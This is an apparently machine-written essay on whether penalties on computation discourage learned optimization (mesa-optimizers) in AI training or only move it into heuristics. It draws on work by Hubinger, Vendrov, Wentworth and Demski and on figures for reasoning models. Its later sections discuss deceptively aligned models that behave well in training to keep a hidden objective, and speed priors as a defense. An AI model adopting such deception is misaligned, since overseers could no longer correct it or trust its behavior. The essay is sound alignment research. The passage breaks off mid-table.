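# Whether penalties on computation prevent learned optimization or only move it

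## Learned search, precomputed skill and penalties on computation

AI safety researchers use the term mesa-optimization for cases where a machine-learning system learns, during training, to run a search procedure of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) coined the term. The designers of a neural network choose a measure of success, and an algorithm such as gradient descent adjusts the network's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its behavior) in small steps to improve that measure. This algorithm is the base optimizer. The resulting weights may encode any program that happened to do well, including one that itself generates options, scores them against an objective it represents internally and outputs the best. Such a program is a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below".

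Designers choose the base optimizer's objective, but they do not directly choose the mesa-optimizer's. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. Its internal objective might be "reach a door" or "reach something red", and both lead to the same behavior in training. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent may navigate competently to the furniture. Because search requires computation, one possible remedy is to penalize computation during training so that the base optimizer selects programs that do not search.

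### One maze, three networks

Suppose a network receives the plan of a maze and has to output a route to the exit. Each maze has ten forks between entrance and exit, and each fork offers left or right. That gives 2^10 = 1,024 possible sequences of turns, exactly one of which reaches the exit. Training might produce any of three quite different programs.

The *search network* generates sequences of turns, traces each one on an internal copy of the plan, and outputs the sequence that reaches the destination. This is run-time search because the network compares candidates while it is in use. In the worst case, it traces all 1,024 sequences of ten turns each, for a total of 10,240 steps.

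The *stored-route network* matches the maze to one from its training and outputs the ten turns stored for it. It is a lookup table, so it has no route for a maze that isn't in the table.

The *rules network* has learned shallow rules of thumb, such as taking whichever branch points toward the exit. It applies them once at each fork, so it needs ten steps. It solves many mazes that were not in its training, but fails on those where the only way out begins with a detour.

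The stored-route network and the rules network are both amortized policies, meaning learned direct mappings from situations to actions. Amortizing computation means doing it once in advance and reusing the result many times. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes the general method as learning to predict the solutions of optimization problems by exploiting the structure that similar problems share, and reports that it can be many orders of magnitude faster than solving each problem afresh. The rules network uses 10,230 fewer steps per maze than the search network, so if it took a million more steps to train, it would make up the difference after 98 mazes.

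On a familiar maze where the rules happen to work, all three networks produce the same route, so an observer who saw only the routes could not tell them apart. Hubinger and colleagues stress that whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm inside it, so good results alone don't show that it is one. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but its designer did the optimizing. Systems can also mix search with learned heuristics, and in some fields such mixtures are the norm. The strong chess and Go programs discussed in the 2019 paper, for example, use learned heuristics to guide a hand-written tree search.

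### Counting optimization in bits

Determining whether a penalty removes optimization or moves it requires a way to measure optimization. The usual unit, the bit, comes from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The number of possible outcomes is divided by the number at least as preferred as the outcome achieved, and the base-two logarithm of that ratio is the optimization power in bits. Picking the best of 1,024 equally likely candidates is 10 bits, and hitting a one-in-a-million target is about 20. Hubinger and colleagues apply the same unit to policies as well as outcomes, and explain it as the number of times an optimizer cuts the space of possibilities in half.

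Any network that solves the toy maze delivers 10 bits. The search network gets them by comparing routes, anew for each maze. The stored-route network got them beforehand from the base optimizer, which had to supply them separately for every maze, so a thousand unrelated mazes need 10,000 bits of stored turns. A network can also combine the two methods. Suppose learned rules settle six of the ten forks and leave 16 candidate routes, and a search then picks the right one. The rules contribute 6 bits and the search 4, and the search takes 160 steps of tracing, where a pure search might need 10,240.

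The number of bits depends on a stated baseline for how likely each outcome would be if nothing were optimizing. If the exits in these mazes were mostly on the right, a route that kept to the right would count as fewer than 10 bits. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate the figure exactly for most real problems.

The unit also measures only the result, not the work that produced it. A commenter on the 2008 essay objected that the formula contains no reference to the number of trials. Here the omission is as much useful as it is a defect, because it allows 10 bits to take a lot of computation in one program and almost none in another. The essay gives an early example of this difference with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, whose programmers did their optimization once, while the machine has to optimize each game individually.

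### Selection and control

The stored-route network and the rules network are not optimizers by the 2019 definition, since neither searches. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argued that "optimizer" covers two clusters of things that should be kept apart.

A selection process compares candidates. Demski's standard case is simulated annealing, which repeatedly constructs a possible solution and scores it. Such a process can produce any element of the space it searches, its early attempts do no harm, and only the final output matters. A control process steers without comparing candidates. A heat-seeking missile, for example, uses sensor readings to correct its course, but it flies only one path, and each correction affects which later corrections are possible. When a selection process hits a small target, the analyst can count the alternatives. For a control process the alternatives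 are hypothetical and the analyst has to supply them, so the number of bits depends much more on judgment.

The essay's examples become progressively more sophisticated. A bottle cap has essentially no sensors or actuators. A thermostat corrects deviations. A plant resembles a very complicated thermostat and achieves a good deal in a difficult environment, although it has no target represented in any one place. A chess program is also a controller, since every move in the game counts, but it chooses its moves by explicit search. Demski regards putting selection inside a controller as the best known way to make it powerful. The search network likewise selects among routes on its internal map, and a walker then follows the chosen route through the actual maze, where a mistake on the map leads to a wrong turn.

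A selection process can also produce a controller, as gradient descent did when it trained the rules network. Even within a search, choosing which candidate to try next is a small control problem, because each trial takes time.

Demski tests several definitions of selection and control but offers no formal one. The best of them equates selection with offline algorithms, where only the end result matters, and control with online algorithms, where each step matters. Natural selection is a counterexample because it is plainly selection but is more like an online process. The distinction is loose, but it affects what a successful penalty would achieve. According to the essay, a controller without any internal search might still be severely misaligned, but it would not explicitly plan a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it has worked out that it can safely stop.

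### What a penalty can count

A computational penalty is any pressure in training against the use of computation. *Musings on the Speed Prior* (Hubinger, 2022) lists several ways to measure computation, based on two models of a computer. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that performs one simple step at a time. Its computation can be measured by the number of steps, either the maximum over all inputs or the average over some typical set of inputs. A circuit is a fixed network of elementary operations called gates. Its computation can be measured by its size, which is the number of gates, or by its depth, which is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output.

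All of these differ from program length, the number of bits it takes to write a program down. A loop that repeats one instruction a billion times is short but slow to run, while a long table of answers is quick to use. The toy maze shows how far the measures can diverge. The figures below are rough, leave out reading the plan, and assume a stored-route network that covers 1,000 unrelated mazes.

| Quantity | What it counts | Search network | Stored-route network |
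|---|---|---|---|
| Serial time, worst case | steps taken one after another | 10,240 | 10 |
| Average operations per input | steps taken on a typical maze | about 5,100 | 10 |
| Circuit depth | longest chain of gates | about 20 | about 10 |
| Circuit size | all gates | about 11,000 | about 10,000 |
| Program length | bits needed to write the program | small, whatever the number of mazes | 10,000 or more |

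The search network's average is half its worst case because it can stop at the first route that works. Its depth is low because a circuit can trace all 1,024 candidates in parallel in ten layers, then find the successful one by pairwise elimination in ten more. A penalty on depth is therefore fairly small for a parallel search, while a penalty on serial steps is a thousand times as large for the same search as for the stored answer.

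The row for circuit size is perhaps the least expected, because the two networks come out nearly equal. A circuit needs gates both to hold each stored turn and to trace each candidate. This agrees with a remark in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that the number of gates is a kind of description length, so a penalty on size already includes a penalty on complexity. A penalty on Turing-machine time does not include one. On its own it does not even yield a proper probability distribution over programs, so one has to add a term for length. Unless that term is strong enough, the penalty favors lookup tables.

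Whether a penalty applies to a program's maximum or average computation across inputs also matters. A limit on the maximum leaves unused computation on easy inputs, which a program could use for something other than its task. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022*, a review of this literature, reports Paul Colognese's argument that penalties on the average are therefore safer. In a plain circuit, the maximum and average both equal the circuit's size, because every gate operates on every input.

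"Fastest" also has meaning only relative to a particular machine. The review gives the textbook example of checking whether a string of length N consists of some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones. On a Turing machine with one tape, the best method takes time proportional to N log N. With a second tape, the machine can copy the zeros and cross them off one by one, which takes time proportional to N. The two methods are different algorithms, so a penalty on "time" could select either, depending on which machine its designer had in mind.

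### How a penalty enters training

The most direct way is to add a cost term to the loss, the quantity that training drives down:

total loss = task loss + λ × computation used

λ sets how heavily the formula penalizes computation. Suppose the search network always finds the exit and takes 10,240 steps, while the rules network fails in 3 percent of mazes and takes ten. With λ at one millionth, the totals are about 0.010 for the search network and 0.030 for the rules network, so the base optimizer favors the search network. With λ at one hundred-thousandth, they are about 0.102 and 0.030, so it favors the rules network. The totals are equal when λ is roughly three millionths. The formula penalizes all steps equally, whether or not they are part of a search, so the search network loses only when the accuracy it adds is worth less than the penalty on its extra steps.

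Penalizing computation in a real network requires a measure of the computation used. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* suggests the total size of a network that grows during training, the average number of activations over a range of tasks, or a direct estimate of the network's circuit depth.

A fixed architecture sets a hard limit on computation, whereas the loss term imposes a penalty that grows with the amount used. A network that passes its input once through twelve layers can carry out only so many operations in sequence, even if more would be useful. If each layer did the work of one layer of gates in the toy circuit, the parallel maze search would not fit, because it needs about twenty. Hubinger and colleagues treat the requirement that a model finish computing when it produces its output as an implicit penalty on time, one that weakens if the model can save intermediate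 results and return to them. The fixed limit does not penalize programs that fit within it, so it does not favor a rule of thumb over a search small enough to fit in twelve layers.

A designer can also let the network learn when to stop, by adding a halting rule that lets it exit early on easy inputs and a loss term that rewards early exits.

### The speed prior

Much of the discussion of these penalties uses the term "speed prior", which is older than its use in AI safety. In statistics, a prior is a set of weights given to hypotheses before seeing any data. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal prior for predicting sequences of symbols. Its hypotheses are all possible computer programs, and a program of length L bits gets the weight 2^−L, so each additional bit halves the weight. The scheme predicts extremely well in theory, but no computer can calculate it. It also ignores running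 time, so a program that runs for longer than the age of the universe gets the same weight as an equally short one that finishes at once.

Leonid Levin's measure of complexity brings time in. For a string x it is

Kt(x) = the minimum, over all programs p that output x, of (length of p in bits + log₂ of the running time of p)

Because of the logarithm, doubling the running time adds one bit to Levin's measure, as much as making the program one bit longer. Suppose two programs print the same route through a maze. One searches for the route, is 40 bits long and runs for 2^20 steps, a little over a million. The other stores the turns, is 55 bits long and runs for 2^4 = 16 steps. The searching program is shorter, but its total under Levin's measure is 40 + 20 = 60 bits, one more than the stored route's 55 + 4 = 59. The stored route would have to run 2^15 = 32,768 times as fast to offset its 15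 extra bits of length, and it runs 65,536 times as fast. This penalty on time is mild compared with the loss term above, where every step adds the same amount.

Jürgen Schmidhuber based the original speed prior, published under that name in 2002, on a procedure related to this measure. He had called the procedure FAST in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (Schmidhuber, 2000). In phase i, FAST runs every program of up to i bits for 2^(i − L) steps, where L is the program's length. Shorter programs thus get more time, and a program produces its output in the first phase whose number is at least its length plus the logarithm of its running time. The prior gives phase i a weight of 2^−i and, within the phase, gives each successful program a weight of 2^−L.

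Program length therefore counts twice in Schmidhuber's prior. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, prove that a program's weight in that prior is, up to a constant factor, 2^−2L divided by its running time. They propose a variant that uses 2^−L instead, which corresponds exactly to Levin's measure. In the maze example, the variant gives the stored route twice the weight of the search. Schmidhuber's prior gives the search 2^−100 and the stored route 2^−114, so a speed prior can favor the slower of two programs, here by a factor of more than 16,000.

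Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, wanted a prior for prediction. He assumed that if some computational process generates the data we observe, that process probably has limited resources. Data that no method can compute within time t should then have a total prior probability of at most the order of 1/t. This assumption yields a predictor that a computer can in principle run, and he used it to make predictions about the future of the universe. Filan and colleagues showed that with either prior, the number of errors grows only logarithmically with the length of the sequence, provided the sequence is deterministic and some program can generate it in polynomial time. Neither prior is itself computable in polynomial time.

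Safety researchers later borrowed the idea for a different purpose. They wanted to influence which program training produces, and hoped, among other things, to rule out programs that use part of their computation to deceive their overseers. They now use "the speed prior" for the whole class of preferences against time, depth or size, usually combined with a preference for short programs. The 2019 paper had already conjectured that penalizing time would disfavor mesa-optimizers.

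Some researchers think a penalty on computation makes learned search less likely, which also reduces the danger that a trained network competently pursues an objective nobody gave it. Others think the penalty only moves the optimization into precomputed skill, compressed heuristics or computation spread over many steps, where it may be harder to find.

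## The case that penalties discourage learned search

Hubinger and colleagues describe mesa-optimization as a form of delegation. The base optimizer can find good actions itself during training, or it can produce a program that finds them later, when it runs. A penalty on running time applies only to the later work, because the loss doesn't count the time that gradient descent takes. Gradient descent makes no decision to delegate, but of two programs that perform equally well, the one that searches at run time gets the worse score. Training should then produce more heuristics computed in advance and less search.

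A penalty on program length has the opposite effect. The 2019 paper's example is a training environment that contains a single long maze. Writing down every turn takes many bits, whereas a general method for finding a path through any maze takes few. A base optimizer that selects for short programs may therefore produce a network that can solve all mazes, even though training required it to solve only one. In the earlier comparison, length alone would also favor the 40-bit search over the 55-bit stored route. Levin's measure favored the stored route only because it also counts time. Hubinger and colleagues expect that, in general, penalizing description length will favor mesa-optimizers and penalizing time will disfavor them.

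They also offer a conjecture, which they call speculative, about Boolean circuits, whose gates operate on true-or-false values. They suggest that neither the shallowest nor the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. The toy maze supports the claim about depth better than the claim about size. The stored routes needed about half as many layers as the parallel search, but the two were nearly equal in size at 1,000 mazes. At 2,000 mazes, the stored routes would need about 20,000 gates and the search about 11,000. Hubinger later argued for a counterexample, so the conjecture can't serve as a guarantee. The delegation argument doesn't depend on a guarantee, because it concerns what training tends to produce.

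### Displacement as the intended result

Under the delegation argument, a penalty on computation works by moving optimization out of run-time search and into precomputed heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues therefore already expected the effect that critics object to when they say the penalty "only moves" the optimization. The disagreement is over whether the move makes the system safer.

A mesa-optimizer can pursue its own objective immediately in a situation that training never covered, whereas a fixed set of heuristics changes only when the base optimizer changes it. In the maze with blue doors and red furniture, a network that searches for red things will find the furniture however the walls are arranged, while a network that has only learned rules about turning will more likely get lost. Getting lost is less dangerous than competently reaching the wrong place. *The Speed + Simplicity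 Prior is probably anti-deceptive* suggests that penalties on computation might also discourage programs that deceive their overseers, because deception takes time too.

This reasoning assumes that coherent goals come from search. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the assumption reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. If a bundle of heuristics can also push consistently toward an unintended outcome, moving the optimization into heuristics helps much less.

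"Risks from Learned Optimization" also calls a time penalty a "double-edged sword", because it could make any mesa-optimizer that survives it more likely to have the wrong objective. An optimizer that pursued exactly what its designers wanted would have to work out, in each new situation, which actions serve that end. An optimizer that pursues a convenient proxy can skip this step, because training has already established that the proxy usually goes along with the real objective. In the paper's example, a child whose only goal was to spread its genes would have to realize that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Humans don't need this calculation because they evolved to dislike pain. A time penalty rewards skipping such calculations, so it may favor a mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective even where one with the right objective would perform better.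 A penalty strong enough to discourage deep search, but too weak to exclude search altogether, could thus leave fewer mesa-optimizers but a larger share of misaligned ones.

### Search on a fixed budget

Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, argued that ordinary training disfavors search even without an added penalty. He was responding to the claim that training favors search because a search procedure with a simple objective can compactly encode a complicated policy. He replied that this holds only if the amount of computation doesn't matter. The shortest sorting program is probably bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order, but it is also one of the slowest. People tend to write short programs because a programmer's time costs more than a computer's, and Vendrov thinks this habit leads them to expect search in trained networks too.

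Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the parameters of a computation whose size is already fixed. Vendrov's illustrative figures are at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiply-and-add operations per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Within such a budget, search takes up computation and memory that a better direct policy could have used. If the network compares 1,000 candidate plans in parallel, each gets 100,000 operations per step and 100 bytes of memory, while a direct policy can devote the whole budget to one answer. Search is the better use of the budget only if comparing many crude evaluations works better than making one careful judgment. Vendrov adds that gradient descent's bias toward short programs is far too weak to make up for the resources search uses.

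The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a similar point while discussing John Wentworth's proposal to find the search procedure inside a trained network and replace its objective. Shah argued that search is inefficient compared with heuristics, and that developers will select very hard for computational efficiency. A model with 10^15 operations to spend can't compare 10^100 plans. It might well compare ten, or even a million, but then most of the optimization has to happen in generating those plans. Finding the best of 10^100 plans takes about 332 bits of optimization. Picking the best of a million candidates supplies about 20 of those bits, so the learned process that proposes the candidates has to supply the other 312.

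Vendrov's argument depends on the budget being tight. A network with spare capacity can use some of it for search without penalty. One participant in a related online discussion made this objection to treating a network's size as a speed penalty. The size limit would matter a lot if good parameter settings were rare and barely fit in the network, but in practice they seem to be plentiful. Among programs that fit, regularization favors some over others by penalizing features such as large weights, and this acts more like a preference for simplicity than for speed. A deliberate penalty on computation would not have this weakness, because it would apply to every step the network uses, even when the network has spare capacity.

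### Where Vendrov expects search anyway

Vendrov acknowledges that some training environments, such as randomized mazes, have few regularities to exploit. Where no shortcut exists, heuristics have no speed advantage over search, so even a weak preference for simple programs could lead training to favor search. In the toy example, the rules network does well only because many of the mazes have exits roughly in the direction the open branches point. Its ten steps would be of very little use in a maze generated to defeat that rule.

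He also limits the conclusion to search. Gradient descent might still produce control processes, perhaps with several levels, that represent a desired state and act to move closer to it, as a thermostat does. These could be genuinely goal-directed. He suspects that search is more brittle than control at the same level of ability and more likely to fail catastrophically in new situations, but he grants that sufficiently capable processes of either kind could be lethal.

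Biological evolution is the standard example of an optimizer that produced other optimizers. A genome is far too small to specify a brain connection by connection, so evolution had to select for compact descriptions. Neural networks currently have no such bottleneck, because gradient descent sets each weight directly. Vendrov notes that future training methods might introduce one, for instance if training were spread across many machines with little bandwidth between them. A commenter thought Vendrov overestimated the bottleneck and called search central to what humans can do. Vendrov answered that humans outdo other species mainly because language and imitation let them accumulate knowledge, not because individuals are especially good at searching. The commenter replied that culture and search both matter, since the heuristics needed to build a steam engine could only be acquired through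 long trial and error. Both came to suspect that they were defining search differently.

The exchange also produced an example that casts doubt on whether moving search elsewhere is a success. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, Go and shogi, examines tens of thousands of positions before each move, and it includes a policy network that proposes moves directly. Vendrov expected that this network does no search when used alone. But it is trained to imitate the results of a search, so he thought it might fail in new situations in much the same way as the search would.

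### Cheaper kinds of search

Vendrov uses "search" for a process that evaluates candidates and returns the best. Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, replied that this definition covers only the crudest method, which he calls "babble and prune". He defines a general-purpose search as one that takes a problem from a broad range and returns a plan that solves it, by whatever means. A person planning a trip to the grocery store sees that their calendar is tight, chooses a free slot, and then picks a store near where they will be at that time, rather than generating complete plans and throwing out the bad ones. Each constraint rules out many plans before the person has considered any of them in detail.

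Such a search relies on heuristics, and if every task needed its own set, a search procedure would have little advantage over a collection of precomputed rules. Wentworth answers that there are general methods for generating heuristics. The best understood is problem relaxation, which means ignoring most of the constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using its solution as a guide to the full one. In a maze, ignoring the walls leaves a straight line to the exit, and the length of that line helps decide which branches to explore first. Heuristics also tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, straight-line distance helps with planning road trips between almost any two cities.

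Search is also recursive. To plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program can first use the same procedure to plan one from Los Angeles to Sacramento. A procedure that accepts any start and end point can therefore solve its own subproblems, which makes one reusable search more compact than a collection of specialized ones. Since Wentworth believes that training favors compact programs, he expects it to find reusable searches when the architecture allows them and the environment varies enough. A commenter, Thane Ruthenis, added that the pressure toward such searches comes partly from the world itself, because agents often face situations for which they could not have memorized a response. Wentworth agreed that this was an important omission.

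Vendrov conceded that general-purpose generators of heuristics were a strong argument for expecting something like A*, a standard path-finding algorithm that uses estimates of the remaining distance to decide where to look next. The argument from recursion convinced him only for recurrent architectures, which feed intermediate results back into the network, and not for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. He still rejected the claim about compactness. Training with weight decay favors small weights, and he saw no reason to equate small weights with short programs. If they were the same, he reasoned, developers should be able to shrink a model such as GPT-3 by a factor of ten or a hundred, but in practice performance fell sharply beyond a factor of about two. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, thought a factor of two was already a lot and had mathematical results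 hinting that favoring small weights and favoring short programs might be roughly equivalent. Vendrov agreed that his position depended on whether they were.

Shah also conceded that the efficiency argument doesn't clearly apply to a program that calls a search procedure recursively on its subproblems. He still expected trained systems to rely mostly on knowledge tuned to their domains and less on search.

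In the toy maze, the mixed network from the earlier example settles six forks by rule and searches the rest, which takes 160 steps. If its rules are right about those six forks, it always finds the exit. With λ at one hundred-thousandth, its total loss is then about 0.002, compared with 0.030 for the rules network and 0.102 for the network that searches everything. The penalty has eliminated exhaustive search, but guided search still has by far the lowest loss. The rules network would beat it only if λ exceeded one five-thousandth, nearly seventy times the value that was enough against exhaustive search.

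### Penalties strong enough to work

A participant in another online discussion doubted that any workable penalty could exclude mesa-optimizers from a system that learns to imitate a person. That task might involve something as demanding as emulating a brain. A mesa-optimizer would probably add little to the computation, so only an extreme penalty on time would separate a program that contains one from a program that doesn't. For example, if the search added a tenth of a percent to the running time, Levin's measure would rise by about 0.0014 bits, and saving a single bit of program length by searching would far outweigh that increase.

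The same commenter thought an extreme penalty on time might make a learning system generalize worse, because designers can push its preferences only so far before it stops learning effectively. Someone else in the discussion defended the speed prior as a guide to which programs training is likely to find. Gradient descent is very simple to write down but takes enormous computation to run. This participant suspected that many other simple methods also turn computation into optimization, and that few more complicated methods achieve the same result with little computation. If so, a learned program would find it hard to optimize powerfully without using a lot of computation. The two positions are compatible, because powerful search may take a lot of computation and still add little to the total for a task that already requires a lot.

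### The evidence from reasoning models

The efficiency arguments predate reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, reports that every frontier model now reasons and that several developers let users set how much. Raising the effort setting of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 lifts its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1 to 76.3 percent, but uses about 2.5 times as many output tokens (words or pieces of words). Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 57 for OpenAI's model at maximum effort on the testing firm's Intelligence Index, with 54.3 million output tokens over the whole test. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)* lists a score of 45, with 12 million tokens. If both scores come from the same version of the index, the extra 12 points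 took about four and a half times as much output.

Users have accepted the added cost of reasoning models. *State of AI* (2026) studied traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. It found that reasoning models' share of tokens rose from a negligible level in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the period studied. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) examined 151 test runs on seven benchmarks and found that in the median run with reasoning, the reasoning accounted for 94.7 percent of the cost.

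These models also aren't bound by the fixed budget that Vendrov's argument assumes. A transformer runs through its layers once for each token it writes, and it can read what it has already written. On problems from the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, the change in DeepSeek's effort setting lengthens an answer from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens. At Vendrov's illustrative 50 serial steps per pass, the longer answer allows 570,000 steps in sequence. The written reasoning also serves as memory, and Hubinger and colleagues expected the implicit penalty on time to weaken when a model has memory. Developers now extend that memory across separate requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test setup that preserves the model's reasoning between requests for reuse. With this setup, the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels in a set of interactive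 puzzles. Vendrov set aside the argument from recursion because transformers don't feed intermediate results back into themselves, but that reason no longer holds for the leading systems.

Developers do not select for low computation at run time when more of it improves the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a shift of part of the computational burden from training to use. Under the delegation argument, a time penalty would cause the opposite shift. But that argument concerns what happens under a penalty, and the developers of these models chose to allow the extra time. Reasoning models are therefore strong evidence against the view that efficiency will keep search out by default, but much weaker evidence against the view that a deliberate penalty would reduce it.

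Relying on memory is still more efficient on some tasks. Wani and colleagues found that reasoning helped a lot where each step constrains the next, as in competition mathematics and programming, but helped little where a question mainly requires recalling facts. More effort sometimes lowered accuracy. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 1.7 percentage points lower at maximum effort than at high effort on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A moderate penalty could remove that sort of reasoning without lowering accuracy.

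Shah has continued to defend the efficiency argument since reasoning models appeared. He says it was always to be expected that a model would get better results by thinking longer, and that this is very different from a model having an explicitly represented goal that someone could locate and replace. He seriously doubts that the first AI systems to transform the world will have such a goal. Long reasoning need not be search, since a model can work through a calculation line by line without comparing alternatives. But a model that tries several approaches to a proof and keeps the one that works is searching at run time in the ordinary sense, whether or not the goal came from the user's request. A penalty on computation would apply to both activities. DeepSeek's figures give a rough idea of the effect on performance. Lowering the effort setting from 100 to 25 reduces the model's score by nine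 points, even though it still reasons for thousands of tokens.

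## The case that optimization moves into the trained policy

Demski doubts the delegation argument's claim that moving optimization out of run-time search and into heuristics makes a system safer. In 2020 Demski discussed minimal circuits, the smallest circuits that solve a given problem, with the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who had given an example of one that simulates another agent. Demski expected a minimal circuit to store something close to the output of a search, compressed using some abstractions, instead of running the search. Such a circuit could still follow the same policy as an agent that searches, which Demski called "exactly as concerning".

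Kosoy answered that the simulated agent presumably searches, so the circuit does too. Who is right depends on how large a table of answers is compared with the search that would produce them. Demski's point about danger holds either way, because a system that looks up harmful actions does as much harm as one that finds the same actions by searching.

### Equal behavior, equal danger

Demski developed the point in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, which uses "mesa-controller" for any learned strategy that effectively steers toward an objective, even one that has only memorized effective interventions. Demski argues that a mesa-controller is as concerning as an equally effective searching system, because the consequences are the same. AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that this definition covers every highly competent policy. In response, Demski proposed excluding policies that are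 "totally myopic". A system that only ever answers the current question may answer badly, but it doesn't push the world in any particular direction.

The objection also assumes that training can write goal-directed behavior into heuristics. Demski thinks it can because no clear line separates searching from remembering. Brute-force search over every strategy is at one extreme. Searches guided by heuristics come next, followed by methods such as binary search, which still step through possibilities but use the structure of the problem to discard most of them. Calculus finds the best value of a function without stepping through possibilities, but it still involves real computation. Decision trees compute very little, and lookup tables almost nothing. A system in the middle of this range can keep its knowledge of the goal separate from its knowledge of the world and combine the two to choose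 an action, which is much of what makes a searching system worrying.

The last premise is that a penalty on computation never penalizes the goal itself. Suppose that in training a red sign hangs over every exit in the toy maze. One rules network takes whichever branch points toward the exit, and another takes whichever branch points toward the red sign. Both take ten steps and fail equally often, so their total losses are the same and the base optimizer doesn't favor either one. Their behavior differs only when someone moves the signs. Demski expects the goals of systems that don't search to be, if anything, further from what the designers intended. Such a system can't work out at run time what a complicated goal requires, so the goal it learns has to make the problem simpler.

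The premise about equal danger is the hardest of these to dispute, but it applies only to a controller that is as effective as a search. It doesn't cover how often training produces such a controller, which depends partly on the form the displaced optimization takes.

### Imitating a search

Optimization can move into an amortized policy when a network learns to reproduce the answers a search would give. Engineers do this deliberately in game-playing programs. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) describes a method called Expert Iteration, in which a network plays games against itself. A slower tree search, the expert, looks for a better move in each position, and training adjusts the network to choose that move directly. The improved network then guides the next round of search, which finds stronger moves to imitate. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large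 Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to language models.

Sometimes the motive is a limit on time. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) trained neural networks offline to imitate a tree search that was too slow for real-time control. This moved much of the computation into training, and the networks still made the choices the search would have made, to the extent that they imitated it accurately. *Training Trace Priors and Speed Priors* predicts that a speed prior would have a similar effect, producing circuits that store the results of compute-intensive calculations in tables covering every case they met in training.

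A network trained to imitate a search copies the search's objective along with its skill. If the search network in the toy maze looked for red signs, a network trained on its routes would also head for red signs, in ten steps instead of thousands. But these examples leave a gap in the argument, because in both imitation methods people built the search first and then trained a network to copy it. Under a penalty on computation, gradient descent would have to find the stored policy without a search to learn from, or develop a search early in training and later replace it with the stored policy.

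### Compressing a table

A compressed policy replaces a long table with a few reusable abstractions. In *Should we rely on the speed prior for safety?*, Carauleanu (2021) considered lookup tables compressed in this way, which might grow much more slowly than the number of tasks they cover. The writer Gwern replied that compression this good would itself be a learned algorithm. Gwern's example was chess endgames, for which complete databases take up petabytes, while the programs that compute them take up kilobytes. If both space and time mattered, Gwern expected a mixture that would store a few megabytes of results for the most common endgames and use them to speed up calculating the rest as needed.

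When optimization moves into a trained policy, compression makes it both more useful and more dangerous. Unlike a lookup table, a compressed policy can apply its abstractions in new situations, whether or not they still serve the designers' purpose. Demski expects realistic policies without search to be heavily compressed, and thinks they would probably follow the same perverse incentives as a planner. For instance, gathering resources helps with so many goals that training could make it a general habit, even in a policy that doesn't plan.

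### Spreading a goal over many rules

Optimization can also be distributed over rules for particular situations, with a switch that selects among them. *Malign generalization without internal search* illustrates this with a thought experiment about a simulated lunar lander. Two flags mark the landing pad, but in training the pad is also always red, and the agent learns to rely on the color. It repeatedly checks where the red ground is and applies one of three rules:

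- If red is to the left, run the left thruster at 45 percent and the right at 50 percent.
- If red is to the right, run the left thruster at 50 percent and the right at 45 percent.
- If red is directly below, run both at 35 percent.

None of the rules compares alternatives, but together they steer the lander to red ground from either side. If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the lander flies competently to the crater. There is almost no computation to penalize here, since each cycle consists of one check and two thruster settings.

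Hubinger, replying to the essay, described the agent as optimization with an objective determined by a switch statement, and said this fits the idea of mesa-optimization well enough. The essay's author thought this description explained nothing, since one could equally call a calculator a maximizer of the probability of displaying whatever its program makes it display. Hubinger's more substantial objection was that simple cases like the lander are easy to construct, but capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk still require optimization, though he was "pretty uncertain about that". Another commenter asked why humans evolved to search over actions if bundles of heuristics would have worked equally well in the same environments.

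The essay argues that a switch could also call elaborate subroutines, for example to prove a theorem or find the fastest route to Paris, and that some of these could search. The agent would then be highly capable, while the error would still lie in the switch. This is a good argument against the view that only a misdirected search can be dangerous, but it is weaker as an argument about penalties, because a penalty on computation would apply to those subroutines. Without them, the lander uses little computation and has the wrong goal, but it is not very capable.

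### The time it takes to deceive

The strongest hopes for penalties on computation concern deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model has an objective that differs from the one in training, and it behaves well during training so that gradient descent won't change that objective. This seems to take extra reasoning. Hubinger explains in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that an honest model and a deceptive one both have to work out how to do well at the task, but the deceptive one must also deduce that it should do well. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* reports the hope that a sharp penalty might "squeeze out" this additional reasoning.

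Yonadav Shavit's *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* makes the comparison more exact by sketching three programs that perform equally well in training. All three search for good actions, but they differ in what they store and what they work out on each task.

| Program | What it stores | What it works out on each task | Length | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | a workable stand-in for the training objective | how to pursue that stand-in | medium | shortest |
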